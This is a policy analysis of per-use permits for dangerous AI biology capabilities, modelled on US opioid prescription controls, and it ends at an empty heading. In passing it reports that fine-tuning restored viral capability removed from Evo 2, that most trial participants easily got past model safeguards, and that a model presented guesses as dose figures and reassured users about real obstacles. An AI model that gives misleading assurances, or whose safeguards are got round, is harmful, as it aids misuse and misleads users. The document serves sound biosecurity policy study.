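# Consumable authorizations for access to dangerous AI capabilities

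## What a consumable authorization is, and why biology tools raise the question

A consumable authorization is a permission that runs out after a stated number of uses, often one. Like a patient whose prescription has no refills, a user who wants to act again needs a new permission. The usual alternative is standing access, which lets an approved user act as often as they like until the approval expires or someone withdraws it. AI companies now have a practical reason to choose between the two. Their strongest models can help with laboratory work that leads to vaccines or to weapons, and the companies want to give vaccine researchers more help than they give the public.

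A virologist studying how influenza escapes antibodies might need help from an AI model that the public cannot get. Under standing access, a company checks her identity and employer in January, and the model then gives her whatever she asks for until the next check a year later. Under a consumable scheme, the company still checks who she is, but she must also describe each hazardous task and have somebody approve it, and the approval ends when the task does. If a thief gets her password in March, standing access gives the thief unrestricted use until somebody notices, for up to ten months. The consumable scheme limits the thief to the approvals the virologist has not yet used, but if she has forty hazardous tasks in a year, she has to request approval and wait for it forty times.

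A permission can specify four things: who may act, for what purpose, how much they may do, and until when. The virologist's yearly approval specifies the person and the end date, but it specifies the purpose only vaguely and sets no limit on quantity, while the per-task approval specifies all four.

A permission is consumable if it limits quantity. The limit caps the loss from any one bad approval and forces a new decision before the next use, but these two effects can occur separately. An allowance of fifty hazardous queries a day caps the loss but forces no decision, because it renews automatically. A monthly review of each user forces decisions but doesn't limit use between reviews. Refills, which are further supplies on an existing prescription, are a mixed case because their number is limited but the prescriber decides only once.

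### How a prescription divides the work

American drug law has used consumable permissions for decades and splits the job of granting them among a regulator, a prescriber and a pharmacist.

The regulator sets rules for classes of people and substances rather than for individual patients. The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025) explains that the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 requires people and firms that handle controlled drugs to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), keep records, and guard against diversion, the movement of a lawful supply to unauthorized people or uses. The prescriber examines one patient, decides whether the drug is warranted, and writes down a name, a drug, a quantity and a date, which nearly match the four items listed above. The pharmacist, who made none of these choices, must judge whether the prescription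 is genuine and serves a medical purpose, and may refuse to fill it. A pharmacist who fills it records the sale and takes the prescription out of circulation, which consumes the permission.

Because doctors prescribe drugs and pharmacists dispense them, a forger has to get past a pharmacist, and a careless doctor's prescriptions appear in the pharmacy's records. An AI company that runs its own access program mostly handles every step itself: it decides which requests are hazardous, vets the person who asks, and serves the answer.

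The Act sorts controlled drugs into five schedules by their medical usefulness and their potential for abuse and dependence, and the schedule determines how strict the rules are. Schedule I drugs have no accepted medical use, and people may lawfully produce or possess them only for federally approved research. Schedule II drugs, such as fentanyl, have a medical use but a high potential for abuse, and federal law allows no refills on their prescriptions. The rules ease from there down to Schedule V. Most prescriptions are for drugs on no schedule, so the strict controls affect only a small share of medicine. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2010 DEA estimate that controlled substances make up only 10% to 11% of prescriptions.

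The law also divides the work of sorting drugs into schedules. Before the DEA can schedule a drug by regulation, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates it. The FDA's scientific and medical findings bind the DEA, and if the FDA recommends against control, the DEA may not schedule the drug. Because the ordinary process can take years, Congress in 1984 let the DEA temporarily place a substance that poses an imminent hazard in Schedule I.

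AI capabilities have no list comparable to the drug schedules. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) note that developers and policymakers have yet to draw clear and consistent boundaries around the capabilities that create the greatest risk. A per-use permit system needs such boundaries to determine which uses require a permit. They would also need revising much more often than the drug schedules, because new models arrive every few months.

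### Which AI capabilities are at issue

Two kinds of AI system matter here. General-purpose language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, can advise a researcher on why a cell culture keeps dying, plan an experiment, or write code for a laboratory robot. Biological AI tools are models trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict, analyze or design molecules or organisms. They output a sequence, and the user has to know what to do with it. Researchers have used two such models, Evo and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. As of Chan and colleagues' review, no published study had experimentally validated an AI design for a new human pathogen.

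Where the model runs matters even more for a permit scheme. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can count and check every request and refuse any of them. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see the requests. Nobody but the user can then count the uses or refuse a request, so a permission that runs out wouldn't limit the user.

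Much of the field is already out of reach in this way. One survey cited by Chan and colleagues identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools it rated potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. The survey found no correlation between how useful a tool was for misuse and how hard it was to get.

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model before they release it. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans from its training data. Other researchers then trained the released model further on 110 such viruses, which restored a modest ability to spot SARS-CoV-2 variants that evade immunity.

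Keeping a design tool's parameters private is not enough if a general model can rebuild the tool from its description. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, has a benchmark in which an AI agent must reproduce published biological AI tools from the scientific papers. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version of OpenAI's flagship model without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, in some cases exceeding the published baseline. This is an argument for requiring permits for the general model as well as the design tools.

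The same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who sends it. A list of the mutations that let a virus escape antibodies shows a vaccine designer what the next vaccine has to cover, but an attacker could want the same list. Something useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes is called "dual-use". Sometimes the two uses differ by a single setting. Chan and colleagues recount how researchers changed a drug-discovery model to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within hours, the model had listed tens of thousands of candidate poisons.

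A filter that sees only the text of a request therefore has to turn away some virologists or serve some attackers. The two groups differ mostly in ways the text doesn't show: their training, their intent, their laboratory access, and whether anyone supervises them there. Companies have responded by vetting people. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are one underlying model, which the company offers to everyone as Fable, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and to organizations that pass a verification program as Mythos.

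### How much AI helps with hazardous biology

Consumable authorizations wouldn't be worth the trouble if the models added little to what a search engine offers. Early studies suggested they didn't add much. An OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants found at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain from GPT-4 over the internet alone, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference between teams' attack plans written with and without a language model. Both were paper exercises using models that are now old.

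The best evidence from a real laboratory comes from a randomized trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 could use only the ordinary internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

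Four of the 77 people with AI finished (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a null result. But nine finishers are too few to settle much. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The smaller outcomes mostly suggest that AI helped. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. In a model fitted afterwards to all the tasks together, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times that of the other group,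 with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group did badly where the work depended on exact sequences and reagents, which the AI models often got wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is relevant to permits because its models ran without the safety filters that normally block hazardous biology. The AI group therefore had roughly what an outsider would get from a borrowed or stolen account with full biology access. With the models of mid-2025, that was at best a modest help to someone with no laboratory experience.

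Results on computer-based tasks are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and compared those who had several language models with those who had only the internet. Novices with only the internet got about 5% right, and those with AI got a little over 17%. The headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1%, and expert virologists without it 22.2%.

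One of the eight sets, a virus design exercise, showed no benefit from AI. Every participant received the key scientific paper at the start, and the group without AI scored slightly higher (58.2% against 53.4%). AI probably didn't help because finding the paper was a large part of what it would have contributed. The written and multiple-choice results also come from only ten people, who alternated between the two conditions, so the exact multiples should be treated with some caution, though the direction of the effect is probably right. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

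Together, the two trials suggest that by mid-2025 AI had removed much of the knowledge barrier for novices but little of the manual one. How long the manual barrier will last is open to dispute. According to an analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, such trials understate the risk because current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Chan and colleagues also describe BioMARS, a system that pairs AI agents with a two-armed robot and grows cells about as well as people do by hand. Nearly half of the internet-only novices failed at cell culture. Developers have started to measure directly how much laboratory work AI can do on its own. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a new evaluation in which OpenAI's model had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory.

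The newest evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need for a new weapon. Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-1 and treats it as though it does, but judges that it does not cross CB-2.

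OpenAI's ratings are similar in spirit. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rates both of its November 2026 models High for biological and chemical capability, one step below Critical. OpenAI had already applied the High rating in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* in July 2025. These ratings are partly precautionary, and they don't contradict the null result in the laboratory.

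Anthropic's judgment draws on tests with people who already know biology. Biology experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. A 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. In a separate exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Each team paired a specialist in using language models with a PhD-level biologist, who was a plant pathologist on two teams and a general microbiologist on three. The plant pathologists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart by their plans. Seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without the model.

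The card also reports that the model made scaling errors of an order of magnitude, presented guesses as dose figures, and reassured users about real obstacles until someone challenged it. Users caught these errors only if they knew enough to challenge the model, and otherwise carried them forward.

The next model, Mythos 5.2, did somewhat better in November. According to its system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), 13 of 16 participants in a bacteriophage exercise said they could not have finished in the time available without the model, and graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days. Still, no plan had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Independent testing of OpenAI's model also points to slow gains. SecureBio saw no step change in GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, excluding questions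 it refused. That is roughly three points above its predecessor and far above the expert baseline of 21.6%.

The tests with experts matter more for permit design than the trials with novices, because people with approved access are selected for being trained, employed and equipped. The models also help these people most, since they can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers. In its June 2026 card for the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, and a dishonest insider at an approved laboratory comes close to being one. Chan and colleagues single out insiders as a distinct risk because they have already passed the identity checks. Under a consumable authorization, an insider would have to state a purpose before every hazardous task instead of only once, as with standing access, though how much that achieves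 depends on whether anyone reads the answers.

### Two tests for every control

Drug regulators, DNA suppliers and AI companies have all tried versions of these controls. The questions for each are whether it reduced harm and how much it burdened legitimate users.

A rule can reduce an activity without reducing the harm it causes. Limits on prescriptions, for example, can leave overdoses unchanged if people find the drug elsewhere or switch to a more dangerous one. A permit on a hosted model could likewise reduce hazardous requests to that model while the people who worry regulators move to an open-weight one. Drug policy can be judged partly by death counts, but there is no comparable data series for biological misuse of AI, and the most feared event would ideally never happen. Evidence about AI controls therefore has to come from proxies, such as how often restricted help reaches someone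 without approval.

A control can burden legitimate users by leaving a patient without a drug or leading a researcher to give up on an experiment. It also creates hassle, the time and effort needed to comply, regardless of what information the control yields. Hassle can undermine the control through front-loading, when people ask for more (or approvers grant more) at the first authorization because the next one will be harder to get. For example, a doctor who can no longer authorize refills may prescribe a larger quantity, leaving extra pills in a cupboard.

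When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that the model's safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Virology and toxicology stayed blocked, so the change helped most biologists but not the virologist with her forty tasks.

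## The end of hydrocodone refills in 2014

From October 6, 2014, American doctors could no longer authorize refills of hydrocodone combined with a second ingredient, usually the painkiller acetaminophen. This combination, which many patients knew as Vicodin, was the country's most widely prescribed opioid. One prescription had previously covered up to six fills, but now each fill required a new prescription. The change is a rough test of how per-task approval would affect the virologist with her forty tasks, because a loose permission became a consumable one on a known date and researchers could measure what happened next.

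### What the refill ban covers

The Controlled Substances Act bans refills of Schedule II drugs, but it lets a doctor authorize up to five refills of a Schedule III or IV drug, to be filled within six months of the date the prescription was written. The DEA compared the two rules in a 2007 regulation published in the Federal Register.

The ban limits how often a pharmacy may fill a prescription, but the doctor still decides its size. Federal law sets no maximum number of tablets or days for an ordinary Schedule II prescription, though some states and insurers do. A doctor can therefore avoid writing a second prescription by making the first one larger, if the larger amount is medically justified.

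The 2007 regulation also relaxed the ban. A doctor may now give a patient several prescriptions for the same Schedule II drug at one visit, covering up to 90 days in all. The conditions, reprinted in LegalFix's *Refilling prescriptions; issuance of multiple prescriptions*, require each prescription to have its own legitimate medical purpose and the later ones to carry written instructions about when the pharmacy may fill them.

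One commenter on the draft objected that these were refills under another name. The DEA correctly answered that each prescription is a separate document, but a doctor can still authorize three months of supply in one sitting. The refill ban now mainly shortens the period a doctor can authorize at once from six months to three and gives the pharmacist a new prescription to judge each time. The DEA rejected a proposal to allow two refills on a single form. It also refused to let a series run without limit, because that would have made Schedule II looser than Schedule III.

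Of the 264 comments, 231 supported the change. Patients in rural areas said that under the ban they drove several hours each way to collect a prescription, and parents of children with attention deficit disorder described missed work and school. Many doctors saw no medical need to see stable patients every month, though others wanted monthly visits because they lower the risk of addiction. Pharmacists liked the series because fewer tablets leave the pharmacy at a time.

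Under *Partial filling of prescriptions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, pharmacies may also split a single Schedule II prescription. A pharmacy that runs short may hand over what it has and supply the rest within 72 hours. A patient or doctor may ask for the drug in portions, all of them within 30 days of the date on the prescription. For people in long-term care or with a terminal illness, the limit is 60 days, and a portion can be as small as a single dose. In an emergency, a doctor may phone in a Schedule II prescription, but only for enough to cover the emergency.

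### The 2014 change as an experiment

Hydrocodone on its own had been in Schedule II since 1971, but Congress put the low-dose combination products in Schedule III. The final rule, DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2014), describes the decade of argument it took to move them to Schedule II. The DEA asked the Department of Health and Human Services for an evaluation in 2004. In 2008 the department advised keeping the products in Schedule III, and a year later the DEA asked it to reconsider. A committee advising the FDA voted 19 to 10 for the move in January 2013, and the department recommended it that December. By then American pharmacies were dispensing nearly 137 million prescriptions for these products a year.

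Economists call this a natural experiment, meaning a change that researchers did not arrange and that affects some people or products but not others. Hydrocodone's rules changed on one day, while the rules for oxycodone, a similar opioid already in Schedule II, stayed the same.

The DEA's 2014 rule changed much more than refills. Doctors could no longer phone in a routine prescription. In some states nurse practitioners and physician assistants are not allowed to prescribe Schedule II drugs, so some of their patients had to find a doctor. The DEA also expected the Schedule II label to make prescribers more cautious. Some states, including New York, had already placed the products in Schedule II under their own laws, so national figures include places where the federal rule changed little. Every study of the rule measures the combined effect of its changes, and none can show exactly how much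 of that effect came from the refill ban.

Some of the 573 people and organizations who commented on the proposal predicted effects that the studies later looked for. Pharmacists and physicians warned that doctors would prescribe more tablets at once to keep patients from running out, leaving extra tablets in people's homes. A supporter of the change expected fewer leftover pills in parents' medicine cabinets. The DEA told the pharmacists that federal law generally set no limit on quantity, which was correct but was also why they were worried.

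Another commenter proposed something very close to standing access, in which states would keep a list of vetted patients, renewed every six months, who could get the drug without the Schedule II requirements. The DEA replied that the law contains no mechanism for vetting patients, and that practitioners must judge the medical purpose each time they issue a prescription. It also rejected a proposal to keep prescriptions of 30 tablets or fewer in Schedule III, which would have applied the stricter rules only to larger prescriptions. The agency held that a drug that meets the criteria for Schedule II must be placed in that schedule.

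### Prescribing across the country

The best-known figures come from Jones, Lurie and Throckmorton (2016), who used a large national pharmacy database to compare the 12 months after the change with the 12 months before. Hydrocodone prescriptions fell by 22% and tablets by 16%, with the largest drops among primary care physicians and surgeons (Walley, *More Restrictive DEA Scheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products*). Pharmacies dispensed 26.3 million fewer prescriptions and 1.1 billion fewer tablets, according to the medical news service MDedge. Lost refills accounted for 74% of the decline.

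The 74% implies that most of the lost refills were not replaced by new prescriptions. A count of dispensed prescriptions includes refills, so if doctors had replaced every lost refill with a new prescription, the total would hardly have changed and new prescriptions would have risen by many millions. Instead, if the percentage applies to the count of prescriptions, the drop consisted of roughly 19 million refills and 7 million new prescriptions. The counts can't show whether patients didn't really need those tablets or needed them but found getting a new prescription too much trouble.

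Tablets also fell by less than prescriptions did, so the average dispensed prescription grew by about 8% (84% / 78% = 1.08). Doctors may have written larger prescriptions to make up for the missing refills. A simpler possibility is that refills were already smaller than average, in which case removing them would raise the average even if doctors prescribed as before.

Comparing two years also counts any decline already under way as an effect of the new rule. In *Decline in opioid prescribing after federal rescheduling of hydrocodone products*, Raji, Kuo and colleagues (2018) followed 9.2 million commercially insured adults and found that hydrocodone prescribing fell by 26% between June 2013 and June 2015. More than half of that period came before the new rule. The rule's true effect on hydrocodone prescribing is probably somewhat smaller than 22%, though still large.

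*U.S. Pharmacist Opinions Regarding the Rescheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products* (Covvey, Pfalzgraf and Cohron, 2015) describes a pilot survey with 56 complete responses from Pennsylvania, Kentucky and West Virginia. More than three quarters of the pharmacists reported a heavier workload, and their opinions on whether the change was achieving its aims were only weakly positive. Because this was a small convenience sample, the direction of the workload change is more believable than the exact percentage.

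### Larger first prescriptions after surgery

The best evidence that doctors adjusted the size of prescriptions comes from Michigan. *Association of Hydrocodone Schedule Change With Opioid Prescriptions Following Surgery* (Habbouche, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used insurance claims from 75 hospitals for January 2012 to October 2015. The study covered 21,955 adults under 65 who had one of 19 common elective operations, went home, and filled an opioid prescription within 14 days. To add up different drugs, it converted each into oral morphine equivalents, the amount of oral morphine with the same strength, so a 5-milligram hydrocodone tablet counts as 5 milligrams of morphine.

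After the schedule change, the average first prescription grew by about 35 morphine equivalents, or seven hydrocodone tablets. The refill rate fell by 5.2%. The total patients received in the 30 days after surgery did not change significantly. These results strongly suggest that surgeons moved tablets from the refill into the first prescription.

The change in the 30-day total was not significant, but the estimate is imprecise. It is an increase of 18.3 morphine equivalents with a standard error of 30.5, which gives a 95% interval from about 8 fewer tablets per patient to about 16 more. The study is therefore much better evidence that first prescriptions grew than that total supply stayed level.

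In the subgroup results of Michigan OPEN's *Association of Hydrocodone Schedule Change with Opioid Prescriptions Following Surgery*, the increase varied by type of surgery, from roughly 4 tablets in orthopedic surgery to 6 in general surgery, 9 in vascular surgery, 13 in spine surgery and 25 in cardiac surgery. The increase was about 12 tablets for patients who had used opioids intermittently before their operation and about 3 for those new to opioids. Surgeons presumably expected the intermittent users to be more likely to run out.

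Other changes could have produced the same average. The sample includes only patients who filled an opioid prescription, so if surgeons stopped giving opioids to people with mild pain, the average among the rest would rise even if no surgeon prescribed more tablets. Part of the seven-tablet increase may also come from a switch to stronger tablets. Oxycodone counts for about one and a half times as much as hydrocodone in the usual conversion, so a surgeon who switched drugs but kept the number of tablets the same would appear to have prescribed more.

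Habbouche and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which compares the trends before and after a date, so their result includes the effects of anything else that changed around that date. A difference-in-differences design would handle this better by comparing patients of surgeons who had relied on hydrocodone with patients of surgeons who had rarely used it. Both groups of surgeons worked through the same years of public alarm about opioids, but the rule mostly affected the first group, so a gap that opened between them in late 2014 would be easier to attribute to the rule.

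### Why approvers front-load

Jennifer Waljee, one of the Michigan researchers, thought surgeons may have worried about uncontrolled pain and the difficulty of getting patients a refill, according to Michigan Medicine, her university's medical center. The paper, quoted by The Washington Times (2018), suggests that restricting prescriptions may have led surgeons to prescribe more where they had no clear guidelines. Surgeons could have prescribed more for either reason without being careless.

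Suppose that after an operation eight patients in ten need 30 tablets and the other two need 50, but nobody can tell beforehand which patients will need more. With refills, the surgeon can prescribe each patient 30 tablets and one refill of 20. Only the two who need more get the refill, so the ten patients take home 340 tablets and use them all. Without refills, prescribing 30 for everybody leaves two patients in pain, perhaps on a Saturday night, until someone writes them a new prescription. Prescribing 50 for everybody avoids this, but the ten patients take home 500 tablets and 160 are left over.

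This is front-loading, and the surgeon's incentives favor it. The surgeon has to deal with phone calls and angry patients when tablets run out, but not with leftover tablets in a patient's home. A refill lets the surgeon postpone part of the decision until it is clear whether the patient has run out. The ban was meant to force a second decision at that point. If the second decision takes too much effort, the surgeon makes it in advance, with less information than before the ban.

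Prescriptions after surgery did shrink later. From 2016 to the end of 2022, the rate of surgical opioid prescriptions fell by 36% and the average amount in them by 46%, according to the University of Michigan's *Surgery patients now less likely to get opioids*. Patients in late 2022 received 66% less in total than in early 2016, though the average prescription was still 44 pills. The refill ban was in force throughout, but it can't explain a decline that continued for years after an initial increase. Surgeons can evidently prescribe much less than they did in 2014, even though renewal is no easier.

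### Other opioids, and patients with cancer

Other drugs partly replaced the lost hydrocodone. In the national data that Walley summarizes, prescriptions for other opioid combinations rose by 4.9% and tablets dispensed by 1.2%, far too little to offset the fall in hydrocodone. But those figures leave out opioids sold without a second painkiller, so they understate the substitution by an unknown amount.

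*Effects of hydrocodone rescheduling on opioid use outcomes*, a systematic review by Usmani, Hollmann and colleagues, covers 44 studies. Twenty-four of them reported a fall in hydrocodone prescribing, ranging from 3.1% to 66%. Prescribing of oxycodone products rose by 4.5% to 13.9% in five studies, tramadol by 2.7% to 53% in nine, and codeine products by 0.8% to 1,352.9% in eight. The 1,352.9% increase almost certainly started from very few prescriptions. When researchers added all opioids together, adjusting for strength, five studies found a fall of at least 10% and two found an increase. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to pool them, and sixteen were only conference abstracts, but total opioid use probably fell by less than hydrocodone use did.

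Few would dispute that patients with cancer need pain relief, so they are a useful check on whether the control distinguished between people by need. It doesn't seem to have done so very well. Among older patients with early breast cancer, the share using hydrocodone dropped from about 55% to nearly 40%, while the share using other opioids rose from around 43% to 50%, with tramadol use increasing most, according to *Effects of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pain Management Practices Among Older Breast Cancer Patients* (2025). Many of these patients got a different drug, but these figures don't measure whether it controlled their pain as well.

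*Hydrocodone Rescheduling and Opioid Prescribing Disparities in Breast Cancer Patients* (2025) found that hydrocodone use was already declining before October 2014, dropped sharply at the change, and then kept declining at about the old rate. Use of other opioids spiked at the change and then tapered off, so the substitution may have been brief. The change was not significantly associated with long-term hydrocodone use in any group, including patients who qualified for both Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older and for poorer Americans. *Impact of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pharmaceutical Pain Management in End-of-Life Lung Cancer Patients* (2025) found no significant drop at the change, only a steady decline across the whole period. Doctors may be willing to go to more trouble for a dying patient.

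### Illicit sales, misuse and overdose

Several commenters had warned the DEA that people who lost access to hydrocodone would buy drugs on the street. *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids* (Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues, 2018) looked for a shift to illicit buying on cryptomarkets, anonymous online marketplaces where outsiders can observe the trade. The researchers' software visited 31 cryptomarkets, typically every two weeks, between September 2013 and July 2016. It recorded what vendors offered, where they shipped from, and how many buyers had left feedback in the previous 30 days, which the researchers used to estimate sales. They then fitted a line to each drug type's share of sales and let the slope change on October 6, 2014.

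After the change, the share of US drug sales on the markets made up by prescription opioids grew about 4 percentage points a year faster than before. By July 2016, 21 months later, it had reached 13.7%, against 6.7% in the model's projection without the change. Sales of prescription sedatives, steroids and stimulants showed no similar shift, and neither did sales of prescription opioids shipped from other countries. Buyers also moved to stronger drugs. Fentanyl was the least purchased of the four main prescription opioids in the summer of 2014, and by July 2016 it was second.

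Some details fit poorly with the idea that hydrocodone patients moved online, though the timing is suggestive. Hydrocodone's share of prescription opioid sales did not visibly change. The share of illicit opioids such as heroin had been rising before October 2014 and decreased afterwards, with borderline statistical significance. Because Martin and colleagues counted fentanyl as a prescription opioid, people switching from heroin to fentanyl would produce much the same pattern. The baseline is also weak, since it covers only about a year and its estimated slope is 2.4 points with a standard error of 4.0.

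Martin and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out other causes. One of them, David Décary-Hétu, argued in Medical Xpress' *US painkiller restriction linked to increase in drug trading* (2018) against concluding that online markets were fueling the opioid crisis, because he thought dealers were responding to existing demand. The study is reasonable evidence that some displacement happened, but weak evidence of how much, because it measures shares of a market whose total size the researchers could not report.

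The evidence is weakest on misuse and overdose, which were the reason for the change. Usmani and colleagues found only limited information on deaths and abuse in their 44 studies. The DEA's rule contains a reason to expect a modest effect. It cites an estimate by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the 10% of opioid patients who go to several doctors for high daily doses account for 40% of overdoses. A ban on refills hardly affects these patients, because they already get a new decision for each supply, from a doctor who may not know about the others.

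### The size of an AI permit

A company would repeat the DEA's omission if it replaced the virologist's yearly approval with one permit per task and let her define the task. She would have good reason to request a permit for "antibody escape in influenza" instead of one analysis of one protein, because she would have to wait for each permit. A reviewer with a full queue would have good reason to approve it. Front-loading would be harder to detect than it is with tablets, which researchers can count afterwards, because requests could become broader in purpose as well as larger in quantity. The company might not notice that its per-task permits had turned back into standing access.

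So the permit needs a maximum size, in a unit that tracks the hazard, such as designs produced or hours of the model's work. Someone other than the person who processes renewals should set that maximum, and it should be large enough for most tasks to finish within one permit. In the surgical example that would be 30 tablets, and the scheme would work only if the other two patients could get more quickly. A reviewer who has already approved a purpose could answer a request to continue it within the hour, and keep the slow examination for new purposes. If renewals were that easy, there would be little reason to make the first permit larger than most tasks need.

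A company that hosts a model can cancel an unused allowance the moment a task ends, whereas a pharmacy can't recall spare tablets, so an overgenerous permit does less damage if it expires soon. Answers the model has already given are harder to recall. A user who expects a long wait for her next permit may use up the current one on questions she doesn't yet need to ask and save the results, and a short expiry date on its own would encourage her to do so.

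A compromise could work like the 90-day series of prescriptions. A reviewer could approve ten related tasks at once, and the system would release one a week. The virologist's forty tasks would then take four reviews a year instead of forty, and a thief with her password would get one new task a week until somebody noticed, plus any tasks she had left open. But the reviewer would approve the tenth task before anyone had seen the results of the first, which is the same kind of drawback that some doctors objected to in 2007.

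## Numbered state forms for each prescription

The refill ban creates no central record of the prescriptions doctors write. Decades before the hydrocodone change, several states dealt with this by issuing the prescription forms themselves. California started in 1939, and Illinois, Idaho, New York, Texas, Indiana and Michigan followed between 1961 and 1988.

### How the forms worked

These schemes were called triplicate prescription programs because each form came in three copies. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps. A doctor bought state-issued forms and used one for each prescription of a Schedule II drug. The doctor kept one copy, often for years, and gave the patient the other two. The pharmacy kept the second copy and sent the third to a state agency, which put it in a database and looked for irregular prescribing.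 New York's forms also carried serial numbers, according to MDedge.

The form was a consumable permission. Writing a prescription used it up, so a doctor who had run out of forms couldn't prescribe, and a forger needed numbered state paper instead of an ordinary pad. The form later went to the state, so it also served as a record.

Much of the effect on supply came from doctors who never got the forms. In 2001, 57.6% of California's physicians requested them, so the other 42.4% could not prescribe any Schedule II opioid. Alpert and colleagues attribute doctors' reluctance to the extra work and to worry that the government would use the copies to question their judgment.

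### OxyContin's launch in five states with forms

In January 1996 Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a tablet that releases oxycodone over 12 hours. People who crushed it got the whole dose at once. Purdue promoted the drug to primary care doctors for long-term pain and falsely claimed that it had little potential for abuse. Five states then still had triplicate programs: California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas.

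Purdue knew the forms were a problem. Through public records requests, Alpert and colleagues obtained internal company documents, including focus group research from 1995. Doctors in triplicate states expected to use OxyContin rarely if at all, and the researchers advised that the drug "should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states". The data don't include launch spending by state, so they can't confirm that Purdue took this advice. But between 2013 and 2016, doctors in non-triplicate states received 44% to 71% more per capita in OxyContin-related meals, travel and gifts than doctors in triplicate states.

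In 2000, distributors shipped over 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person to the other states as to the triplicate states. But shipments of hydrocodone, whose combination products were then in Schedule III and needed no triplicate form, were nearly identical per person in the two groups throughout. If doctors in the five triplicate states had simply been more cautious about opioids, they would probably have prescribed less hydrocodone too.

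Alpert and colleagues estimated the effect on deaths with a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in overdose death rates after 1995 in the other states with the change in the triplicate states. The design assumes that the two groups' rates would otherwise have changed in parallel, as they had before 1996. The triplicate states had the higher death rate before the launch, partly because of cocaine, but the other states overtook them within a few years.

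From 1996 to 2000, the other states had 5.46 overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people. Alpert and colleagues attribute 1.29 of these to the states' greater exposure to OxyContin. Without it the rate would have been 4.17, so the exposure raised deaths by 31% (1.29 / 4.17). The same calculation gives 68% for 2001 to 2010 and 76% for 2011 to 2017. Over the whole period, Alpert and colleagues estimate that the other states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths, and 45% fewer involving opioids, if they had been triplicate states when OxyContin arrived.

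The gap kept growing even though all five states had dropped their triplicate forms by 2004. Purdue's sales force concentrated on the doctors who already prescribed the most, so states that began with little OxyContin continued to get less attention. When in 2010 Purdue replaced the original tablet with one that was harder to abuse, many users switched to heroin, and fentanyl later entered the heroin supply. States with more OxyContin had more users who could make that switch.

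### What else could explain the gap

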